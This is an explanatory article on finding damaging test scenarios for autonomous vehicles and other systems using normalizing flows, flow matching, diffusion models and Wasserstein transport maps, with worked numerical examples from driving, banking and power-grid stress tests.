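# Finding worst-case scenarios for autonomous systems with flow models and transport maps

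## Why search for damaging scenarios instead of listing them by hand?

Stress testing means running a system under harder conditions than usual to learn where it fails before anyone gets hurt or loses money. Engineers and regulators stress test cars, power grids and banks, usually under conditions that people write down in advance. Researchers have also developed an alternative, in which they train a generative model to turn ordinary conditions into damaging ones. A generative model is a program that produces new examples resembling its data, and here researchers train it against the system they are testing.

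In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in operations such as logistics, hospitals and power supply. They say average performance is a weak guide in these settings because rare conditions can account for most of the harm. They point to a recall by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, which a US regulator disclosed in December 2025, over a software issue that could let its cars pass stopped school buses. They also claim, more contentiously, that a close match between the generated scenarios and reality is a secondary concern when data are scarce.

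### A car, a cyclist and some terms

A self-driving car approaches a junction while a cyclist comes from a side street. The car's driving software is the *system under test*, written θ, and the testers leave it unchanged throughout a test. A *scenario*, x, is a list of numbers that fixes everything outside the software: the cyclist's speed and path, the position of a parked van that blocks the view, the grip of the road, and the error in each sensor reading. A *simulator* takes θ and x and computes, moment by moment, where the car and the cyclist go.

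From the outcome the testers work out the *loss* ℓ(θ, x), a number that rises as things go worse. Minus the smallest gap between car and cyclist, in metres, will do here: a pass at three metres scores −3 and contact scores 0. If the testers regard any gap of half a metre or less as a failure, they set the threshold c at −0.5, and the *failure region* is

F = {x : ℓ(θ, x) ≥ c}.

F depends on both the car's software and the street. Changing the braking routine changes the shape of F, even if cyclists behave the same way.

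The *nominal distribution* P describes how often scenarios occur in ordinary operation. Testers either estimate it from traffic recordings or assume it. It is only a model of the *true process* P*, the unknown distribution of scenarios that the car will meet on the road. The failure probability p is the probability that P assigns to F.

Formal verification tries to prove that F is empty, but it has to consider every possible execution and often can't handle large systems. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) therefore concentrates on methods that treat the system as a black box, where testers feed in scenarios and observe the outputs without needing a model of the system's internals.

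### Tests that people write in advance

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) lists 21 named scenarios for rating new human-driven cars. Five involve a cyclist, who may cross from the near side, from the far side or from behind an obstruction, ride ahead in the same lane, or come the other way across a junction as the car turns. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) adds fixed complications such as poles, parked cars and headlight glare. In one, a wall 8.5 m long hides the cyclist. Its edge is 3.25 m from the side of the car and its face is 3.75 m from the cyclist's path. The cyclist dummy gets a 2 m run-up, then travels 4.5 m at a steady speed, which at 15 km/h, for example, takes just over a second.

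For driverless vehicles, regulators have relied less on a fixed list. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, including a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In March, a co-chair of the drafting group had explained that the drafts relied more on safety management, a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs. This approach leaves manufacturers with much of the work of finding difficult cases.

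Power-grid operators use a rule instead of a catalogue. Under the N-1 criterion, a grid of N components must keep running within its limits after losing any one of them, such as a line, transformer or generator. Operators check this by removing each component in turn in a simulation. The test covers every single loss at a given level of demand, while no vehicle catalogue is complete in this way. But a storm can take down several lines at once, and a grid with 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs of losses and about 166 million triples.

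Bank supervisors write a scenario as a narrative and assign numbers to it. The severely adverse case in the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* uses 28 variables to describe a global recession from early 2026 to early 2029. US unemployment climbs to 10%, share prices fall by about 58% and house prices by 30%. In the results the Federal Reserve (2026) published in June, the 32 banks together absorb nearly $708 billion of hypothetical losses, and their main capital ratio drops from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, above the required minimum of 4.5%.

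These tests have real merits, and a search algorithm does not automatically share them. The Federal Reserve put its scenarios out for public comment before it used them, so banks could object in advance. Any laboratory can build Euro NCAP's wall, and a manufacturer whose car hits the cyclist behind it can see exactly what went wrong. Comparison between cars, or between banks in the same year, is fair because everyone faces the same thing. (Comparison across years is shakier. In the 2025 scenario US output fell by 7.8% and share prices by 50%; in 2026 the figures were 4.6% and 58%.)

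A list written by hand can cover only a small part of the scenario space. Suppose ten numbers describe the cyclist's approach and the testers try ten values of each. That takes ten billion runs, and they can still miss a failure that occurs between the tested values.

People also choose the points by looking backwards. Euro NCAP said its 2026 changes would expand its tests to reflect real-world accident patterns, which is sensible for cars with human drivers but does little to reveal mistakes that only software makes. Banks' stress tests had a similar weakness before the financial crisis. The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) found that scenarios drawn from past market events had missed the risks in new products at the centre of the crisis. Even the scenarios banks considered severe had typically produced losses no bigger than a quarter's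 earnings. When risk managers proposed extreme scenarios, boards and senior managers often dismissed them as implausible.

That last complaint is hard to answer without a measure of plausibility. In *Systematic Scenario Selection*, Flood and Korenko note that "severe yet plausible" scenarios are widely discussed but have never been unambiguously defined. Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, warns that a hand-picked list can omit dangerous combinations and overemphasize shocks too far-fetched to guide a decision. Deo instead derives scenarios from the mathematics of rare events.

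### Plausible, severe and useful

An older answer came from finance, where the Basel rules required banks' stress scenarios to be plausible and severe, and to suggest some action to reduce the risk. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, turned each requirement into something a computer can calculate.

For plausibility they used the Mahalanobis distance. If r is a vector of economic factors with mean μ and covariance matrix Cov, the distance is

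Maha(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ Cov⁻¹ (r − μ)],

roughly the number of standard deviations between r and normal conditions, with correlations taken into account. A combination that runs against the usual correlations counts as further away. The same idea works on the road: a cyclist at 35 km/h is unremarkable going downhill and very odd going up.

Finding a severe scenario then becomes an optimisation problem. The tester picks a limit k, admits every scenario with Maha(r) ≤ k, and looks for the one with the lowest expected profit. Raising k allows more severe but less plausible scenarios, and the tester can state how much plausibility is lost.

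Breuer and colleagues compared a hand-picked scenario, a 3% fall in output, with the worst scenario at the same distance from the mean, 5.42 standard deviations. They used model portfolios of 100 loans worth 1 million in total, in euros or Swiss francs, to borrowers rated B+ (weaker) or BBB+ (stronger).

| Loan portfolio | Expected profit, normal conditions | Output falls 3% | Worst case, equally plausible |
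|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss francs, B+ | 16,001 | 15,950 | −98,101 |
| Swiss francs, BBB+ | 15,999 | 15,870 | −95,591 |
| Euros, B+ | 16,000 | 14,249 | 13,291 |
| Euros, BBB+ | 16,000 | 15,811 | 15,626 |

The hand-picked recession was a reasonable choice for the euro loans, but it was nearly harmless to the franc loans. An equally plausible scenario produced a loss of almost a tenth of the franc portfolio, more than the 8% of regulatory capital behind it. How severely a scenario tests a system depends on the system, so nobody can judge the scenario without examining the system.

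Guessing the direction of the danger does not work well either. For the stronger borrowers with franc loans, the worst scenario within four standard deviations was a weaker franc, which slightly reduced the bank's income. Within six, it was a much stronger franc, which increased the borrowers' debts and pushed them into default. A tester who simply enlarged the worst mild shock would have weakened the franc further and missed these defaults.

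Breaking the worst case down by factor makes it useful. Breuer and colleagues moved each factor alone to its worst-case value and measured how much of the total loss this explained. For the weaker franc borrowers at k = 4, the exchange rate explained 65.3% and the other factors together about half a percent, so a bank should hedge the currency. The remaining third of the loss appeared only when several factors moved together, so tests that move one factor at a time cannot reveal it.

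The worst case a tester finds depends a good deal on how they draw the boundary of the plausible set. Earlier work fixed the probability inside the set, for instance at 95%, instead of its radius. Breuer and colleagues describe two managers with the same bond portfolio, one of whom models it with 150 factors and the other with 310. Both use a 95% set, but the second gets a maximum loss 1.4 times as large because, for normally distributed factors, a 95% ellipsoid has a radius of about 13.4 standard deviations in 150 dimensions and about 18.8 in 310. Fixing the radius k removes this discrepancy.

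Breuer and colleagues say their search guarantees that no harmful but plausible scenario is missed, but this holds only within their model. They estimate the distribution from historical data, so what counts as ordinary still depends on the past, even though the search can reach combinations that never happened. They also need the factors to follow an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution. That may be tolerable for interest rates, but it is a poor fit for a cyclist at a junction, where the average of a left turn and a right turn is a path into the opposite kerb. Methods based on transport maps still use a measure of harm and a limit on departure from ordinary conditions, but they shift a whole distribution of scenarios instead of a single point and can learn distributions with far more irregular shapes.

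### Three aims of testing

People who search for failures can have very different goals, and a method that works for one goal may be useless for another. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) includes a toy problem that illustrates this. The scenario is one number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails if that number is above 5 or below -5.

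*Falsification* is the search for at least one failure, regardless of how likely that failure is. In this example, finding either 7 or −40 would be enough.

*Sampling the failure distribution* means drawing failures in the proportions in which they would occur in practice. The failure distribution is P cut down to the failure region and rescaled:

P(x | x ∈ F) = P(x)/p for x in F, and zero elsewhere.

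In the toy problem, half the samples should lie just above 5 and half just below −5, with more than 90% within half a unit of the threshold. Values as high as 7 would be very rare.

*Estimating the failure probability* means finding p itself, which is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ here. Corso and colleagues single this aim out as important for acceptance and certification. (They also treat the search for the most likely failure as a task of its own; that is the peak of the failure distribution, and says nothing about how many other peaks there are.)

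Delecki and colleagues criticize falsification methods for tending to settle on a single failure, and *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) makes the same criticism. One of Delecki and colleagues' test cases resembles the example of the cyclist at the junction. A car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing, and at each time step six numbers set the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and speed. Without disturbances, the car stops in time. A collision might come from a misread position or from a pedestrian who suddenly speeds up. These faults need different repairs, so an engineer who sees only one of them will not fix the other.

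The aims also differ in how accurate P needs to be. A failing scenario can still falsify the system when P is wrong, provided the scenario could really happen. But every error in P in the region where the failures lie carries over into an estimate of p. The claim that fidelity is secondary is therefore much stronger at the outset for falsification than for the other two aims.

### What it costs to wait for a failure

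The plainest method serves all three aims: draw scenarios from P, run them, and record the failures. Its drawback is the wait. If runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the first failure arrives on run n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹p, and the expected number of runs is

Σ n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹p = 1/p.

For the toy problem, 1/p is about 1.7 million runs. This is only the average number needed to see a failure, so after 1/p runs there is still a 37% chance of having seen none. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 3/p runs. Estimating p with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100/p runs, because the error after N runs is about 1/√(Np).

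Suppose the car fails at the junction once in a million crossings and a simulated crossing takes ten seconds. One machine would need about 116 days, on average, to find the first failure and 32 years to estimate the failure rate to within 10%. A thousand machines would cut the 32 years to twelve days, so the method can still be feasible. But each tenfold reduction in the failure rate multiplies the simulation time by ten, and safety-critical systems tend to undergo this kind of testing late in development, when their failures are already rare.

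Random testing is slow partly because it wastes information. It records a crossing with a gap of 60 centimetres and one with a gap of three metres as "no failure", although the first is the better place to look next. A search guided by the loss uses that difference, and Corso and colleagues describe optimisers, planners and learning algorithms that all work this way. Such a search is faster, but it doesn't produce scenarios with the frequencies they have under P. If 60 of its 100 scenarios end in a collision, we can't conclude that the car would collide in 60% of scenarios drawn from P.

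## What is a deterministic generative model, and what does determinism give a tester?

A tester searching for damaging scenarios needs to change a scenario slightly and see how the loss responds. This is easiest when the scenario generator's only source of randomness is an input the tester can also set by hand. In a deterministic generative model, that input is a random vector z, the *latent input*, drawn from a simple distribution, usually a standard normal. The model applies a fixed map G to z to get the scenario x = G(z), so the same z always gives the same x.

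A model that produces only the speed of the cyclist at the junction could use G(z) = 15e^(0.3z) km/h. A draw of 0 gives 15 km/h, a draw of 1 gives 20.2 km/h and a draw of −1 gives 11.1 km/h. A realistic model would produce every number in the scenario at once, and G would be a neural network trained on traffic recordings.

Mathematicians call the distribution of x the *pushforward* of the distribution of z. The input z can be real data as well as noise. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a map T that adds a fixed amount to every draw from historical demand P. The pushforward T#P is then a distribution of higher demand, which we can sample by drawing from P and applying T. A transport map that turns ordinary scenarios into damaging ones works the same way, with a more complicated T.

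### Normalizing flows

If G is invertible, each scenario comes from exactly one latent input, and the model is a *normalizing flow*. The tester can then calculate how densely the model's scenarios cluster around any x, using the change-of-variables formula:

ρ(x) = φ(G⁻¹(x)) · |det ∂G⁻¹(x)/∂x|.

Here φ is the density of the latent input. The first factor measures how common the latent input that produces x is. The second corrects for stretching, because where G spreads latent inputs over a wide range of scenarios, each scenario gets a smaller share of the probability.

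For the cyclist, the inverse is z = ln(x/15)/0.3, and its derivative is 1/(0.3x). At 25 km/h, z is 1.70, the normal density is 0.0936 and the derivative is 0.133. Their product is 0.0125, so about 1.25% of the model's cyclists ride between 24.5 and 25.5 km/h. At 15 km/h, the same calculation gives 0.399 × 0.222 = 0.0887, about seven times the density at 25 km/h. This ratio is the product of a factor of 4.3 from the rarer latent draw at 25 km/h and a factor of 1.7 from the greater stretching there.

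To train a flow, researchers adjust G to maximize the density of the recorded scenarios. This is slow when there are many variables, because the determinant takes a lot of computation. Xie and Cheng (2025) explain in *Flow-based generative models as iterative algorithms in probability space* that early flows such as NICE, Real NVP and Glow used special network layers to reduce this computation, usually with some loss of accuracy.

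### Continuous flows and flow matching

A continuous flow replaces the single map with a gradual movement,

dx/dt = v(x, t), from t = 0 to t = 1.

The variable t measures progress through the generation, not time on the road. The point starts at z, moves with a velocity v given by a neural network, and becomes a finished scenario at t = 1. If v is smooth enough for each starting point to have a single path, running the equation backwards recovers z, so the network needs no special layers to make the generation reversible.

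While individual points move, their density changes according to the continuity equation,

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρv) = 0.

Probability moves like a fluid, and none of it appears or disappears, so log ρ changes at the rate −∇·v for a point that moves with the flow. In one dimension, the velocity v = 0.693x doubles every starting value by t = 1. Its divergence is 0.693, so log ρ falls by 0.693. This halves the density, as expected when the same probability covers twice the distance.

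Training such a model by maximum likelihood is slow, because the computer has to solve the equation again and again and trace gradients through every step. *Flow matching* turns the problem into ordinary regression. The computer draws some noise z, a recorded scenario x₁ and a random t, and marks the point xₜ = (1 − t)z + t·x₁ on the straight line between them. Something travelling along that line at constant speed has velocity x₁ − z, so the network learns to predict this by minimising

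E‖v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − z)‖².

The computer pairs noise with recordings at random, so the lines joining the pairs cross, and a single point can have several target velocities. The least-squares fit is their average. Xie and Cheng include a proof that this average velocity carries the noise distribution to the data distribution.

Suppose half the recorded cyclists end up 3 m to the left and half 3 m to the right. Halfway through the generation, a point 1 m to the right could lie on the line from −1 to +3 or on the line from +5 to −3. A normal draw of 5 is very rare, so the average velocity is almost exactly that of the first line, 4. If the point keeps that velocity for the remaining half unit of t, it arrives at 3. At the centre the two directions cancel out, so positive draws end on the right and negative draws end on the left.

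### Diffusion models, with and without the noise

Diffusion models learn to reverse a gradual process of adding noise. In a standard version, each recorded scenario follows

dX = −X dt + √2 dW,

where W is Brownian motion, until practically nothing but noise remains. The network learns the *score*, ∇log ρₜ(x), which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. To generate a scenario, the usual sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards with the help of the score, adding a little fresh noise at each step. Two runs from the same starting point will therefore produce different scenarios.

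But the same trained network can also generate scenarios without the added noise. During the noising process, the density follows the Fokker–Planck equation,

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρx + ∇ρ).

Since ∇ρ equals ρ∇log ρ, the right-hand side is −∇·(ρv), with

v(x, t) = −x − ∇log ρₜ(x).

This is again a continuity equation, so points that move smoothly with velocity v have the same distribution at every t as points that move randomly. Solving the *probability-flow equation*, dx/dt = v(x, t), backwards turns a diffusion model into a deterministic generator. Cheng and colleagues point out that this generator gives the same distribution of scenarios as the noisy sampler. In practice, errors in the learned score and the numerical steps make the match approximate.

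The individual paths differ, though. Once the noising process has reached a standard normal distribution, the score is −x and the velocity is zero, so every point in the deterministic version stops moving. In the random version, the points keep moving at random even though their distribution no longer changes.

### What a tester gains

Determinism lets a tester replay a crash from the model's input z, but this alone is a modest benefit, because the tester could save the scenario x instead. Saving z is more useful for exploring around the crash. A small change in z gives a similar scenario, and a series of small changes shows how far the failure extends. With a noisy sampler, fresh noise could easily hide the effect of each change.

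An invertible model also lets the tester trace a scenario back to its latent input and judge how unusual it is. A cyclist at 25 km/h has a z of 1.70, and 4.4% of draws are higher. With ten latent numbers, the squared length of z averages 10 and exceeds 30 in fewer than one draw in a thousand. The tester can also do this for scenarios the model did not generate, such as a reconstructed accident. If G is linear, the length of z equals the Mahalanobis distance that Breuer and colleagues used to measure plausibility. However, the result can depend on the choice of flow, because two flows can produce the same distribution of scenarios and still assign different latent inputs to the same scenario.

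For continuous flows with many variables, Xie and Cheng note that programs often estimate the divergence by a random approximation, so the computed density has some error. The density also depends on how the tester expresses the variables. The cyclist model has its highest density at 13.7 km/h if the tester uses speed in km/h, but at 15 km/h if the tester uses the logarithm of speed. A tester who ranks failures by density could therefore get a different order after switching from one to the other.

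For a search, the gradient is probably the most valuable of these tools. By the chain rule,

∂ℓ/∂z = (∂G/∂z)ᵀ ∂ℓ/∂x.

At 25 km/h, the speed rises by 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 km/h per unit of z. If every extra km/h brings the cyclist 4 cm closer to the car, the loss rises by 0.3 m per unit of z. With hundreds of latent numbers, a single gradient gives the effect of a small change in each one. But the last term, ∂ℓ/∂x, requires derivatives through both the simulator and the car's software. A tester who can only observe outputs has to search over z by trial and error.

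### Is randomness a liability?

Dai and colleagues argue that randomness suits creative work but is a liability in operations, where it causes inconsistent outputs, occasional violations of hard constraints and failures that are difficult to diagnose. Their main examples are generators that make decisions, such as a language model that allocates scarce resources or a diffusion model that plans a vehicle's path. The argument is persuasive for such generators, because a planner that keeps a safe distance in 999 of 1,000 runs and fails unpredictably in the other is very hard to certify.

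It is weaker for a generator that only supplies test scenarios. An odd scenario uses one simulation run, and variety is part of the purpose. Dai and colleagues also want constraints to hold throughout generation, but the simulator runs only finished scenarios, so for testing, usually only the finished scenario needs to be feasible.

Testers can also make a noisy sampler repeatable by saving the seed of its random number generator. A diffusion sampler that produces ten numbers in 50 steps, with fresh noise at each step, is then a fixed map of 510 random numbers, ten at the start and ten more per step. This map can have gradients, but it has no inverse, because many sequences of noise lead to the same scenario. The advantage of a flow over a seeded diffusion sampler is therefore a short latent input that the tester can recover from the scenario.

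Dai and colleagues offer flow models as a design pattern and do not claim that these perform better in experiments. They accept that diffusion models can also run deterministically, through the probability-flow equation, and describe their claim as one about architecture rather than one family of models. They also acknowledge that determinism does not guarantee safety by itself and can spread a wrong specification faster. If a designer wrongly caps cyclists' speed at 25 km/h, the generator will apply the cap in every scenario and replay, and the tests will never include a cyclist riding downhill at 35 km/h.

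It is still reasonable to prefer a design that puts the randomness at the start, where testers can record it, and builds the constraints into the map. Some constraints are easy to build in. If a scenario divides a fixed 100 MW of lost power among several plants, a velocity whose components always sum to zero keeps the total at 100 MW throughout. A diffusion sampler can do the same if the designer restricts its noise to directions that leave the total unchanged. The benefit here comes from the constraint, and determinism mostly makes it simpler to enforce and check.

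Exact replay also requires a fixed numerical solver, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. A computer follows a flow in finite steps. With the velocity 0.693x, a starting value of 10 should end at 20, but ten equal steps of Euler's method, the simplest solver, give 19.5, and a hundred give 19.9. Running the ten steps backwards from 19.5 gives 9.5 instead of 10, so tracing a scenario back to its latent input also introduces an error. Testers need to save the solver and its settings along with z.

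### When the same test gives two results

A repeated scenario produces the same loss only if the simulator and the system under test behave the same way again, and in driving tests they often don't. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, reports the results of running 220 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, without changing the scenario or the driving software. In 96 of the scenarios (43.6%), the number of safety violations varied between runs. One motorway scenario had six different outcomes in ten runs. In one run, a second car cut in ahead of the test car and caused a severe crash, while in a different run the second car was further back and the test car recovered from a lighter collision.

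The problem varies a great deal between set-ups. Osikowicz and colleagues also tested MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, with different driving software, and only 3 of 1,000 scenarios had varying results. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) tried five combinations of simulator and software and found that between 1% and 74% of tests switched between pass and fail, depending on the combination. In one of their CARLA tests, the car avoids a bicycle ahead in the first run and hits it in the second.

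CARLA runs on a game engine, and game engines prioritize speed over repeatability. They carry out many calculations in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) points out that rounding errors alone do not make a program unpredictable, since the same program on the same hardware makes the same errors if it performs the operations in the same order. Graphics chips can also change that order, so the same concern applies to the generator if its neural network runs on one.

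Chance and colleagues ran six simple tests at a junction 1,000 times each, with a fixed time step and fixed routes for every vehicle and pedestrian. They calculated the standard deviation of each position across the repeats and recorded the largest. They then looked only at runs that used at most 75% of the computer's capacity and ignored everything after a collision.

| Junction test | Largest spread, all runs | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
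|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without collision | practically zero | practically zero |

The largest differences occur after a collision, when the tester already knows that the car has failed. They matter more if the loss depends on how severe the crash is. Rare deviations are also easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were nearly identical and the other three were off by more than 10 cm.

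These limits may not be enough for full driving tests. In the CARLA experiments of Osikowicz and colleagues, all 220 scenarios diverged at some point, 217 of them within the first three observations, which suggests that the divergence mostly begins when the simulator sets up the scene. Average similarity between runs fell below 10% within 12 simulated seconds. The runs were more alike than that figure suggests, because the measure multiplies the similarities of all the observations and actions so far. After 12 seconds there are about 480 of these, so the product falls to about 10% even if the average similarity at each one is 99.5%. In 124 scenarios, all ten runs still had the same violations. Osikowicz and colleagues add that the latest CARLA release is supposed to be more repeatable, which testers can check before they rely on it.

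Sometimes the variation comes from the system under test. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many failures of Baidu's Apollo driving software were not fully reproducible, mainly because Apollo was not deterministic. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) studied a robot arm whose controller, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, uses flow matching to choose its movements. The controller draws new noise each time, so the arm may grasp an object in one run and miss it in the next. A flow model's output can be repeated only if the noise, z, is saved.

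With this kind of variation, the failure region no longer has a sharp boundary. Each scenario has its own probability of failure, and one run gives little information about it. A scenario that fails one time in five has an 11% chance of passing ten runs in a row. A search that keeps the highest-loss scenario will also tend to pick one that happened to have a bad run. Amini and colleagues compared a random search that ran each test once with one that ran each test several times and kept the worst result. The search with repeated runs found between 12 and 888 more failures, but it counted a test as a failure even if only one of its runs went wrong.

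Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, which takes 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes. Once a search has found a failure, shortening the scenario can make the failure easier to reproduce. Valle and colleagues shortened tests for their robot arm, a small rover and an elevator control system, and reran each one to check that the same kind of failure still occurred. For the rover, they started the simulation closer to the place where it left the track. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because random differences had less time to build up before the failure.

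## How does a transport map act as an adversary?

The flow models described so far imitate ordinary operation, so most of their scenarios are harmless. To generate damaging ones, a tester needs a way to make scenarios worse and a limit on how far they can change. Both come from *distributionally robust optimisation*, a branch of operations research that allows for errors in the estimated distribution P.

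Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as a blend of two older approaches. Stochastic programming picks the decision with the lowest average loss under P, and so relies on P being right. Robust optimisation ignores probabilities and picks the decision that does best in the single worst scenario of a given set. Distributionally robust optimisation uses an average, but takes it over the worst distribution Q in a collection called the *ambiguity set*:

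min over θ, max over Q in the ambiguity set, of E[ℓ(θ, x)] with x drawn from Q.

The maximisation is the "adversary". For any system θ, it finds the distribution of scenarios with the highest expected loss.

A stress test needs only the maximisation, because the system is already built and θ stays fixed. Robust training also solves the minimisation, changing θ as the scenarios get worse. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) develops its method for training, whereas *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) focuses on finding the worst distribution for a given system. Testers should distinguish between the two uses, because scenarios left over from training one system target that system's weaknesses and may be easy for another.

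### How far can the scenarios move?

The most common limit in this work is the *Wasserstein distance*. Imagine P as a pile of sand that we have to reshape into Q. A transport plan says how much sand goes from each point x to each point y, and the distance comes from the cheapest plan:

W₂(P, Q)² = the minimum, over all plans, of the average of ‖x − y‖².

If every cyclist at the junction rides 3 km/h faster, the distance between the old and new distributions of speed is 3. If the fastest 1% ride 30 km/h faster and everyone else stays the same, the distance is again 3, because √(0.01 × 30²) = 3. With δ = 3, the limit W₂(P, Q) ≤ δ therefore permits a small change everywhere or a large change in a few scenarios, and which is more damaging depends on the loss.

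It is often easier to replace the hard limit with a charge for moving:

max over Q of E[ℓ(θ, x)] − W₂(P, Q)²/(2γ).

Xu and colleagues derive this from the hard limit with a Lagrange multiplier equal to 1/(2γ). The penalty parameter γ works like an exchange rate between distance and loss. At γ = 2, moving a scenario by one unit costs 0.25 units of loss, moving it by two costs 1, and moving it by four costs 4. A larger γ makes long moves cheaper. (How to choose γ from data is a separate problem, which depends on how far P can be trusted.)

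How far scenarios move under a given penalty depends on the scale of the loss. If the tester switches the loss from metres to centimetres, every loss becomes 100 times larger but the penalty for moving stays the same, so the scenarios move much further. Two systems tested at the same γ can also face different amounts of stress, because scenarios move further for the system whose loss rises more steeply. To compare systems fairly, it is better to fix δ and find the γ that matches it for each system.

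### From distributions to maps

Searching over every possible distribution is impractical. Brenier's theorem, a result about the most efficient way to transport probability, reduces the problem to finding a single function.

A transport plan may split the sand at one point between several destinations. If P puts all its probability at 0 and Q puts half at −1 and half at 1, the plan has to split it. But if P spreads its probability evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the plan can send the left half to −1 and the right half to 1 without splitting any point. Brenier's theorem generalizes this second case. If P has a density, so that no single point carries any probability, the plan that minimizes the average squared distance moved sends each x to exactly one destination T(x). The plan is then a map, and Q is the pushforward T#P.

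This lets us replace the search over Q with

max over T of E[ℓ(θ, T(x)) − ‖T(x) − x‖²/(2γ)], with x drawn from P.

The two problems have the same maximum. Any map T gives one way of transporting P to T#P, though not necessarily the optimal one, so the penalty in the map problem is at least W₂(P, T#P)²/(2γ). The map problem's maximum therefore can't be higher than the original's. It can't be lower either, because Brenier's theorem gives, for every Q, a map from P to Q whose penalty is exactly W₂(P, Q)²/(2γ). Xu and colleagues prove the result formally.

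The map problem also breaks into separate problems, one per scenario. Nothing in the formula links the destination of one x to the destination of another, so the best map is

T(x) = the v that maximises ℓ(θ, v) − ‖v − x‖²/(2γ).

For each ordinary scenario, the adversary looks for a nearby scenario that does more harm than the move costs. If the loss is smooth, the gradient of this expression is zero at the best v, which gives

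T(x) = x + γ∇ℓ(θ, T(x)).

The scenario moves in the direction in which the loss rises, by γ times the slope at its destination. Because the destination isn't known in advance, a computer usually has to approach it in steps. Working backwards is easier, because a tester who has a damaging scenario y can calculate the ordinary scenario it came from directly, as y − γ∇ℓ(θ, y), as long as each x has a single best destination. An engineer can then compare the two scenarios to see what changed.

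P can be a flow model G trained on recordings, since a flow model has a density. A stressed scenario is then T(G(z)), and a saved z reproduces it, as before.

If P is only a list of N recorded scenarios, it has no density and Brenier's theorem does not apply. Even so, Gao and Kleywegt (2016) show in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that a map is almost enough under the hard limit. Whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that moves each recorded scenario to a single place, except for at most one scenario that it splits in two. Xu and colleagues object to lists for a different reason. The solution covers only the recorded scenarios, while a learned map also gives a rule for new ones.

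The same pointwise problem also solves the version with a hard limit. Gao and Kleywegt, and independently Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved a result that in the present notation says

the worst expected loss within δ = min over γ of { δ²/(2γ) + E[max over v of ℓ(θ, v) − ‖v − x‖²/(2γ)] }.

The right-hand side depends only on P and one unknown number, γ, so the tester can draw scenarios from P, solve the small problem for each and adjust γ.

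### An example with a formula for the answer

In their 2026 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues give a case simple enough to solve by hand. A scenario has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are independent and standard normal under P. The loss is x₁. For each scenario, the adversary maximises

v₁ − [(v₁ − x₁)² + (v₂ − x₂)²]/(2γ).

Changing x₂ increases the penalty without increasing the loss, so v₂ = x₂. The derivative in v₁ is 1 − (v₁ − x₁)/γ, which is zero at v₁ = x₁ + γ. The worst-case map is therefore T(x) = x + γe₁, where e₁ = (1, 0). It shifts the whole distribution right by γ without changing its shape.

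Suppose the system fails when x₁ ≥ 3. Under P this happens with probability 0.00135, or about once in 740 scenarios. After the shift, a scenario fails if its original x₁ was at least 3 − γ. The failure rate is 0.023 at γ = 1, 0.159 at γ = 2 and 0.5 at γ = 3.

None of these figures estimates how often the system will fail in service, because the tester can get almost any failure rate by increasing γ. The direction of the shift and the distance needed to reach a given failure rate are more useful. Here, the direction shows that x₁ matters and x₂ does not. If a redesigned system reaches a failure rate of 0.159 only after a shift of 2.5 instead of 2, it has more margin against this kind of change.

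The formula is simple because the loss has the same slope everywhere. With a loss of 0.2x₁², which gets steeper away from zero, the map multiplies x₁ by 1/(1 − 0.4γ), which is 5 at γ = 2. At γ = 2.5, the gain from moving a scenario outgrows the transport cost, and the map sends scenarios to infinity. Blanchet and Murthy note that the worst case is always infinite if the loss grows faster than the transport cost. A loss with a maximum, such as the negative of the gap between car and cyclist, avoids this problem.

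### Can one map find several failures?

Some falsification methods converge on a single failure. A transport map has some protection against this, because it starts from all of P and moves each scenario in a direction that increases that scenario's loss. In the toy problem from Delecki and colleagues, the system fails when x is above 5 or below −5. With |x| as the loss, the map moves positive scenarios further right and negative ones further left. At γ = 3, the failure rate rises from 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ to about 4.6%, split equally between the two sides.

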